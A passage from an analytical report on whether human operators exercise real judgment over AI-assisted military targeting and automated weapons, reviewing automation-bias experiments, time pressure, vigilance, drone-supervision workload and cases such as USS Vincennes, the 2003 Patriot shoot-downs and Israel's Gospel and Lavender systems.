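The trainees had reasons to disregard the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. They trusted their own eyes instead, and most remained confident in their decisions even when they were wrong. Some found the clips too slow to create any urgency, and a gunner with two seconds to decide might depend on a label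 much more.

### Yielding to random advice

American civilians behaved very differently in a simulated drone campaign. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 135 university students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, and a symbol on each image marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to launch a missile.

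The robot disagreed with participants in half of the 12 trials, whether or not their answers were correct. When it disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and online participants in 67.3%. In those trials, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Participants almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with.

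The researchers tried to make participants take the decision seriously by showing them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and by explaining that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot introduced itself as fallible and left the final choice to the participant. People still yielded to it, whether it was a life-sized humanoid in the room or a machine on a screen that displayed its opinion as text.

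"Overtrust" fairly describes the outcome, but participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was worthless, because they never learned whether an answer was right and could not look at the symbol again. People in the online group rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. They were wrong to believe this without evidence, but given that belief, deferring was sensible. In both groups, participants who kept their answers had been more confident in them beforehand than those who changed them.

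Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" based on the robot's assessment than to change "enemy" to "civilian". The Israeli soldiers were similarly more cautious when a strike would harm more people. In both studies, people seem to have wanted more than a machine's output before they would kill.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying threats. Analysts do not identify targets by remembering a symbol they saw a fraction of a second earlier. But they sometimes have to judge a recommendation without access to the evidence behind it, and the experiment gives reason for concern about their judgment in that situation.

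### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what participants could check and in what the researchers counted, as the table shows.

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Partly, within seconds | Changed answers, right or wrong | 23% changed after advice |
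| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Yes, in the rounds used | Right answers given up on wrong advice | About 8% of cadets' rounds and 18% of civilians' |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More easily with added detail | Approval of strikes | Less approval for AI intelligence than for human intelligence |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Yes, by watching the video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | No significant effect of labels |
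| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 American students and adults | No, only from memory | Reversals after random disagreement | 58% and 67% reversed |

Whether people could check the machine's answer explains much of how far they yielded to it. They yielded most when the evidence had disappeared and least when they could see it on video. This agrees with earlier research in which automation bias was worse when the machine's answer was hard to verify. The ability to check does not explain everything, since blurring the Australian footage should have made the labels more influential and apparently did not, though that round was too small to be conclusive.

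The Australian researchers told trainees that the labels could be wrong, and the trainees ignored the labels. Holbrook's robot gave much the same warning about itself, but people followed it anyway, so the warning does not fully explain why the trainees ignored the labels. A warning may help only if people have something else to rely on.

The experiments also differ in whether they included a human adviser for comparison. Holbrook and colleagues did not include one, so their participants might have deferred just as often to a person who sounded confident. Cadets in the West Point study treated AI and human advice almost alike. Some of what looks like trust in machines may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. If so, replacing the software with a human analyst would not remove the problem.

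These experiments are weak evidence that soldiers resist bad advice and civilians do not, because only the West Point study gave both groups the same task, and its civilians were much worse at recognising aircraft. Military trainees can also make serious errors without advice from a machine, as the Australians did with the camera.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments lasted long enough to tire anyone. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. Nobody could die as a result of a decision, which might have made participants careless or spared them the fear that distorts judgment in combat. It is therefore hard to guess whether they judged better or worse than real operators would.

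No participant faced pressure from a commander either. The Israeli participants could reject a strike without explaining themselves to an officer who wanted it. Kahn and colleagues note that military procedures could require people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A person who shows no bias when tested alone might then still approve wrong targets at work. They suggest studying this in experiments with teams.

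The participants also received wrong advice far more often than users of a good system would. The AI was wrong about half the time in the aircraft test, and Holbrook's robot disagreed with participants at random half the time. An analyst who has used a good system for months may have seen it fail only once or twice. Since people tend to check less when a system is consistently accurate, the participants were probably more alert than such an analyst would be. But long experience could also help, for example by teaching an analyst which kinds of building the software tends to misidentify.

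No participant could have learned which situations made errors more likely. The researchers inserted the errors at random or to a fixed design, while real software usually fails in patterns, for example on objects missing from its training data. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the adviser was equally unreliable in every situation.

The aircraft and drone experiments also required participants to commit to an answer before they heard the advice, which is one of the better-supported remedies for automation bias. An analyst who opens a file that already names a house as a target lacks this safeguard and may never form an independent opinion about the house.

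## Time pressure, workload and loss of attention

Participants in the targeting experiments started fresh and made one decision at a time. Operators in the field may have only seconds to decide, watch for hours with nothing to do, or supervise a dozen drones at once. Under any of these conditions, even a person who understands the weapon and trusts it to the right degree can fail to exercise good judgment.

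### Decisions against a deadline

A short deadline causes trouble only if the task needs longer. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several measures of time pressure. The one that best fitted a study of 197 people divides the shortfall in time by the time required:

$$\text{time pressure} = \frac{T_r - T_a}{T_r}$$

Here *T<sub>r</sub>* is the time the task requires and *T<sub>a</sub>* is the time available. If an analyst needs five minutes to compare a target nomination with recent imagery and gets 20 seconds, the shortfall is 93% of the time required. A naval officer who needs four seconds to recognise a missile and has ten is under no time pressure by this measure. A policy that requires "adequate" time is therefore hard to apply until someone has measured how long the decision takes.

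People rely on AI somewhat more when they are in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment that measured how much weight 28 participants gave to an AI system's advice. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The increase is statistically significant but small, and it does harm only when the advice is wrong.

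When people get time to examine a case also matters. According to research cited in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, people rely more on AI if they have had little time to look at the case before its suggestion appears, and follow it less blindly if they have enough time afterwards. A force that can give an analyst only a minute might therefore do better to show the imagery before the software's conclusion.

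Stress can push people towards approval, but the same paper notes that it can also lead them to reject correct solutions or to delay, which is dangerous in an operator whose job is to stop a weapon in automatic mode.

None of this shows how accuracy in identifying targets falls as the deadline shortens. The aircraft test that Kahn and colleagues gave to West Point cadets comes closest, with limits of 7 and 10 seconds. Its practice rounds had no time limit, but they also had no obscured images and gave immediate feedback, so comparing them with the real rounds cannot isolate the effect of time. A better experiment would show the same images to similar people with different limits, such as 5, 20 and 60 seconds, and count both the errors they catch and the correct targets they reject.

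### How long it takes to understand a situation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive weapons. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven.

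Those figures partly rest on a driving study, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). Its 34 participants watched animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the other cars on a plan of the road. Their accuracy in placing the cars levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The study therefore gives little support for treating seven seconds as nearly enough. An operator also has to work out what an object is and what its crew intends, which is harder than judging its speed.

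ARI's five-second minimum also conflicts with its own argument that an operator with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shoot-downs of friendly aircraft in 2003, cannot process a recommendation and override it. If that is true, five seconds is too short to help. ARI accepts that a minimum would not guarantee good oversight and calls it a precondition. For reviewing nominated targets, it would be a very weak one, because one analyst could approve 5,760 targets in an eight-hour shift and still comply.

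The people in the driving study were watching the scene from the start, whereas someone whose attention has drifted must first notice that something needs attention and then work out what has happened. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from an automated car. Stopping a weapon takes less physical skill than steering, so the figure does not transfer directly. But it shows that counting an operator as back in control once they have a hand on the button can be misleading.

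### Long watches and passive monitoring

Attention to a dull display declines quickly. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. In the experiments he published as *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

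An air-defence console is more interesting than a blank dial, and it can sound an alarm when it detects a threat. But it can't warn the operator of an error its software hasn't detected, so if a friendly aircraft is wrongly labelled as a missile, the operator has to notice the mistake unaided. Such errors are also far rarer than Mackworth's double jumps, which came about 24 times an hour.

Passive monitoring also causes what researchers call the "out-of-the-loop" problem. People who watch a system do a task are worse at taking over when it fails than people who have been doing the task themselves. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants solved navigation problems at one of five levels of control, from working alone to leaving every decision to an expert system. The researchers then removed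 the system.

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, participants who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after it failed. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as other participants but understood less of what those facts meant. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. An operator of an autonomous weapon could therefore report everything on the screen correctly and still be slow to see that the engagement was going wrong.

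*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this finding to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with occasional requests for permission, develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence comes from software developers. An armed force could easily adopt and test its suggested remedies, such as rotating the people on watch and keeping up their skills.

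The study that most closely resembles supervising military drones is *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013). Thirty people each supervised several simulated, largely autonomous vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time and became less able to stay focused over the session.

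Distraction did not consistently harm performance, though. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best scored only 1% below the winner by switching regularly between the screen and other things, which gave the vehicles just enough attention. Operators could supervise search drones this way, because little is lost if they look up a minute late. But this approach would not suit a weapon that may need to be stopped within ten seconds, because the operator may be looking away at that moment.

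### How many drones one person can handle

Giving bored operators more drones to watch would keep them busier, and it would also save money. Researchers estimate how far this can go from two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable state. The maximum number of identical, independent vehicles, which researchers call "fan-out", is then

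$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose each drone can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While one drone runs alone, the operator has time to attend to three others, so one operator can handle at most four drones.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, object that this assumes drones never have to wait. In practice two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one needs help. They add the waiting time (*WT*) to the formula:

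$$N = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each interaction involves 20 seconds of waiting, the limit in the example falls from 4 drones to 2.5. Even that is an upper bound. With no waiting, an operator with four drones would be busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would lower the limit without waiting from 4 drones to 2.8.

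Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for an operator's attention in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them serving officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. Problems that the participant had not noticed caused 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Those waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when a drone waited because the participant was dealing with another.

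Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of a scheduling aid the participant used. The 36% reduction occurred with the most automated version, in which drones armed themselves and fired unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This version closely resembles an operator-supervised weapon. Participants still had to check that an attack was appropriate and that the drone was going to the right target, and they missed some of the drones' problems. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are not reliable, but the main cause of delay was the same in both sessions.

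The limit varies greatly with the task. In early tests by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), results levelled off at about eight robots, but some tasks have no such plateau. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sending the same command to many vehicles can raise the limit. If one 20-second command directs ten drones, the interaction time per drone is two seconds and the first formula gives a limit of 31 drones.

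That calculation is reasonable for moving drones around, but much less so for judging attacks. If ten drones find ten different targets, one command does not give the operator even two seconds' worth of knowledge about each target, let alone enough to assess it. For a drone that can attack by itself, neglect time is how long the operator can look away without losing the chance to stop a wrongful attack. If the drone can select and hit something within ten seconds and checking the target takes 20, the formula gives 1.5, so in practice the operator can supervise only one drone.

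### Trials with one operator and many drones

Under American civil rules, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations. Many military drones also need at least one trained operator each, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. Armed forces are trying to reduce the number of operators needed per drone.

The best-documented attempt to have one person supervise a large robot swarm comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can. In November 2021, at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, two commanders mostly took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and small drones through a mock town. On the main test days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and at least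 30 simulated ones. Shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours. The researchers estimated each commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and 3.2% of 12,181 estimates counted as overload.

Two features of the study make the 3.2% figure less reassuring. Both commanders had been on the project team for four years, so they knew the system far better than ordinary soldiers would. Their virtual-reality headsets also left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and used a modelled average instead. That average does not show the moments when a commander had too much to look at, which may have been the hardest part of the job.

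In the swarm trial, the commanders did not have to identify anyone, because coded tags on walls and boxes represented civilians, enemies and explosives. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up its meaning and triggered the response. The commander chose tactics for groups of vehicles, such as surveying a building, and usually left the software to pick the vehicles. In an account from Oregon State University, Julie Adams compared this to a quarterback selecting a play in American football. Other team members watched for safety problems, changed batteries and ran the system that passed on the commands. The trial is good evidence that one person with a supporting team can direct the movements of a large swarm, but it did not test whether that person could judge a hundred uses of force.

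Swarms also change size during a mission, as drones fail or an operator takes over a colleague's drones. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people online to watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it compared with clips where the number stayed the same. Several participants described feeling stressed or panicked when the number jumped. Software could report a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues point out, so the task measures how well people keep track of a swarm more than how well they would run one. Testing operators only with a constant number of drones would miss this effect.

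On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. An official quoted in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) said it would cut operators' workload. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants operators to command the vehicles by describing the effects they want and the constraints in plain language. Operators could then give orders faster, but they would also have to check how the software had interpreted each order, and a vague constraint such as "avoid civilians" could leave a lot to interpret.

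Companies are also developing systems that let one person control several drones. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight tests of a French system meant to put a swarm under one operator, and its *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* covers a similar demonstration by an Israeli manufacturer. Showing that one person can fly several drones is easier than measuring how often that person notices one heading for the wrong target, which buyers also need to know if the drones are armed.

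### Deadlines set by staffing and by physics

The time available to review each nominated target depends largely on choices about staffing and pace. In an eight-hour shift, one reviewer can spend 9.6 minutes on each of 50 targets, but only 20 seconds on each of 1,440. Press reports have described approval times of about 20 seconds in Gaza. The table shows the average time per target if reviewers divide the work equally and take no breaks.

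| Targets per shift | One reviewer | Five reviewers | 29 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 minutes | 48 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 300 | 1.6 minutes | 8 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 1,440 | 20 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

A force that nominates 1,440 targets in a shift needs 29 reviewers to give each target as much time as one reviewer could give each of 50. If reviewers spend only 70% of the shift reviewing targets, a single reviewer has 6.7 minutes for each of 50 targets, or 14 seconds for each of 1,440. These averages also don't show how far one doubtful case can set a reviewer back. At 20 seconds per target, an analyst who spends an hour checking whether a family has moved into a house falls 180 targets behind.

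A commander may have good reason to hurry the review of a target, for example if its crew will drive a rocket launcher away within minutes. That reason does not explain a short deadline for reviewing a house that will still be there tomorrow. A force that says it had no time for a longer review should be able to say which targets were about to move and why it could not assign more people to review the others.

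In missile defence, the missile's distance and speed limit how long the operator has to decide. Because of the curve of the Earth, a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at five metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in just over 90 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second in about 30. The operator has less time than that to decide, because the software needs time to establish a track and the ship must fire before the missile arrives.

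Adding operators doesn't give a crew more time before a missile arrives. Extra people can divide the work, so that one watches for friendly aircraft while another follows the threat, but they also need time to talk to each other. A navy can gain some time by putting a radar on an aircraft, where it can detect threats further over the horizon. Otherwise it has to make decisions earlier, for example by finding out which friendly and civilian flights to expect before anyone switches on automatic mode.

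### Whether automation frees time for hard cases

Supporters of automation can reply that it also frees time. If software handles the routine work, people can concentrate on the few cases that need judgment. There is some evidence for the first part of this claim, that automation frees time. In *Plan or not* (2014), an experiment on remote search and rescue, giving a robot the ability to plan raised the estimated number of robots one person could manage from 1.66 to 2.30. By the first formula, the share of the operator's time taken up by one robot fell from about 60% to 43%.

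Saving operators time on one task does not necessarily free their attention for more important ones. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, participants with the two most automated aids dealt with each problem faster. But one of those aids highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, and participants who had it became fixated on improving the schedule, a less important task. They lost track of the drones and took longer to respond when the drones needed attention. Participants with the aid that fired automatically did better, though they too overlooked problems.

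Software that directs people's time to the hard cases must also identify those cases correctly. Suppose it clears 1,390 of 1,440 nominations and sends the remaining 50 to an analyst, who has 9.6 minutes for each. If 1% of the cleared nominations are wrong, about 14 wrong targets go forward without human review. This may be better than giving all 1,440 a 20-second glance, if the glance would have caught almost nothing. It is worse if the software assigns high confidence to some targets that a person would immediately recognise as mistakes, such as a school with children in the yard.

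The saving also lasts only while the workload stays the same. If better software halves the time an analyst needs for each target, a commander can use the time saved for more careful review or for twice as many attacks. In the second case, the analyst has no more time for doubtful targets than before.

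## Human judgment in actual military operations

Real operations combine pressures that researchers mostly study separately in experiments. Four cases dominate the debate: an American warship's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot batteries' downing of two friendly aircraft in 2003, Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, and the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. Official inquiries examined the 1988 and 2003 cases in detail, but most public information about Gaza and the 2026 campaign comes from journalists, who often rely on anonymous sources.

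The table gives a verdict on the four conditions for judgment in each case.

| Case | Understanding | Trust | Time and attention | Ability to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | Failed for one identification device | Failed, mainly between crew members | Failed | Held |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Failed | Failed | About a minute, with little outside information | Existed, but training discouraged delay |
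| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Failed | Unclear, because the director had not meant to fire | Short | An ambiguous order removed the safeguard |
| Gospel and Lavender | Disputed | Disputed | Failed by one account, which the military disputes | Not established |
| Maven in the Iran war | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner's normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

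The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts the main part of this account. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called "still a matter for human judgment". One operator labeled Flight 655 "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, and about three minutes later another tagged it as an F-14 fighter on the large display that senior officers used.

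Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's movements and its transponder code, which an aircraft sends in reply to a radio query. The inquiry compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports and recollections.

| | What the data showed | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Falling as the aircraft came close, to about 7,800 feet |
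| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a Mode II code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor, about three miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

The F-14 label probably came from a misleading reading. An operator used a separate device to query the airliner's transponder just after take-off and left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept receiving signals from near the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator saw the Mode II code and announced an F-14. A colleague queried the airliner again and got only Mode III, but remained convinced it was a fighter.

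Accepting the reading resembles automation bias more than algorithm aversion. The operator needed to know that someone had to move the device's listening range by hand, and the inquiry recommended a review of how the Navy trained people to use the device.

The mistake about altitude came later, when the airliner was about 15 miles away. Until then, the captain, Will Rogers, had received correct figures. Then the same colleague, a petty officer who coordinated tactical information, began reporting that the airliner was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. The inquiry also considered whether the petty officer had simply confused altitude with range. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet,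 which matched the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

Captain Rogers's adviser on air threats did not check his console before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. Rogers relied on the adviser. He kept his own display on the gunboats, and the large display did not show altitude in real time.

"Rejecting correct machine output" therefore applies, at most, to the petty officer. The captain and his adviser never looked at the correct altitude. They trusted their colleagues too much, and replacing Aegis with more people would not have prevented that error.

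Kahn and colleagues are right that the machine's data were better than the crew's beliefs. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this, arguing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and that a hostile pilot could have used a civilian code and corridor as cover.

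Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks. Rogers could not have resolved every doubt, but the adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance, so that error had more to do with lost attention than with lack of time.

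Rogers was able to refuse. He had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 miles, then held off because the aircraft was not giving off a fighter's radar signals. When one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain considered the aircraft's path, its lack of radar signals and past experience, and judged that it was no threat. The comparison is imperfect, because Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not heading for the ship. But it shows that people could reach the right conclusion with much the same information.

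Crowe's first public account said the airliner was diving and was outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The recorded data showed that both claims were wrong.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a British Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they queried the aircraft's transponder, received no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

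The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its pilots did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and knew less than usual about what else was in the air.

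The ministry also criticised the crew's training, which taught them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising general types of threat but not spotting false alarms. The ministry's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning only that it lacked its own links to headquarters. The ministry says the crew launched the missile, so the incident resembles the accept-or-reject experiments.

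*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the second shoot-down happened differently. John Hawley is a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

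Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The standby rule was supposed to give people a chance to refuse, but it depended on everyone remembering that making the batteries "ready" meant they would fire.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight, because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had taught them. US Central Command likewise found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Crews can therefore follow their procedures and rules while exercising little judgment.

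#### Training and misplaced trust

Tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information did not reach operator training, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Crews mainly practised fixed routines. An Army board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

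An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. Hawley had warned about overreliance on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. Yet after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Much of the failure of understanding and trust therefore occurred years before the friendly fire incidents.

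Patriot did its main job of missile defense well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic operation was much better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

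With so many friendly flights, a substantial share of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false. A system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 sorties. If it also detected all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. American Patriot units actually shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two shootdowns made up 18% of the units' 11 engagements. Operators who knew only that the software rarely misidentified an aircraft would have trusted its alarms too much.

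The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that crews need to question the system but doubts that people can supervise it reliably through long, quiet watches. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The Pentagon already required "positive human control" over such systems, but officials sometimes treated that as little more than having someone at the console.

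After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took over approval of every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. This gave people a clearer chance to refuse a shot, but often left too little time to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas, so nobody found out whether the rule would have let any through.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. But the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in fiscal 2015 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, and that two earlier rounds of tests had shown the same problem.

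### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Habsora, or Gospel, system suggests buildings and facilities to attack, and its Lavender system identifies people. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to their family, according to The Conversation.

The best-known allegations come from an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, which Fortune (2024) covered. Intelligence officers told the publications that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that people sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

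The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Defenders of Israel's procedures add that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets and that a commander makes the final decision. Such a process could be thorough even if one step takes 20 seconds, but it could also consist of several people quickly approving a target on the same weak evidence.

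A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that Habsora quickly generated hundreds of new targets so that the bombing could continue at its initial pace. Kahn and colleagues rely on this reporting to conclude that the accounts of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the problem was the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

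Under this explanation, the commander who sets the threshold makes the most important decision, rather than the analyst. Suppose software accurately estimates that 2,000 people each have a 90% chance of being militants and another 3,000 each have a 70% chance. A threshold of 90% produces 2,000 names, about 200 of whom are not militants. Lowering it to 70% produces 5,000 names, about 1,100 of whom are not militants. An analyst who only checks that each name meets the threshold will approve every name on either list, however long the check takes.

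If that is what happened, the commander may have understood the software well, trusted it no more than it deserved, and had enough time to choose a stricter threshold. The four conditions would then have held, but a requirement for human judgment would not have prevented the commander from accepting too much risk to civilians.

But the two accounts are compatible. Evidence that commanders accepted low thresholds does not show that analysts spent longer than 20 seconds on a target. A low threshold also makes careful review more important, because more of the names are wrong. Practices may also have varied, so an officer who describes 20-second approvals and one who describes thorough checks could both be telling the truth. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders.

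The Post's investigation also described an error that a reviewer might catch. The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that an internal audit found the software could not distinguish coded conversations from ones about fruit. An Arabic speaker who heard the whole call could often tell the difference, but an analyst who saw only a score could not, even with an hour to review it.

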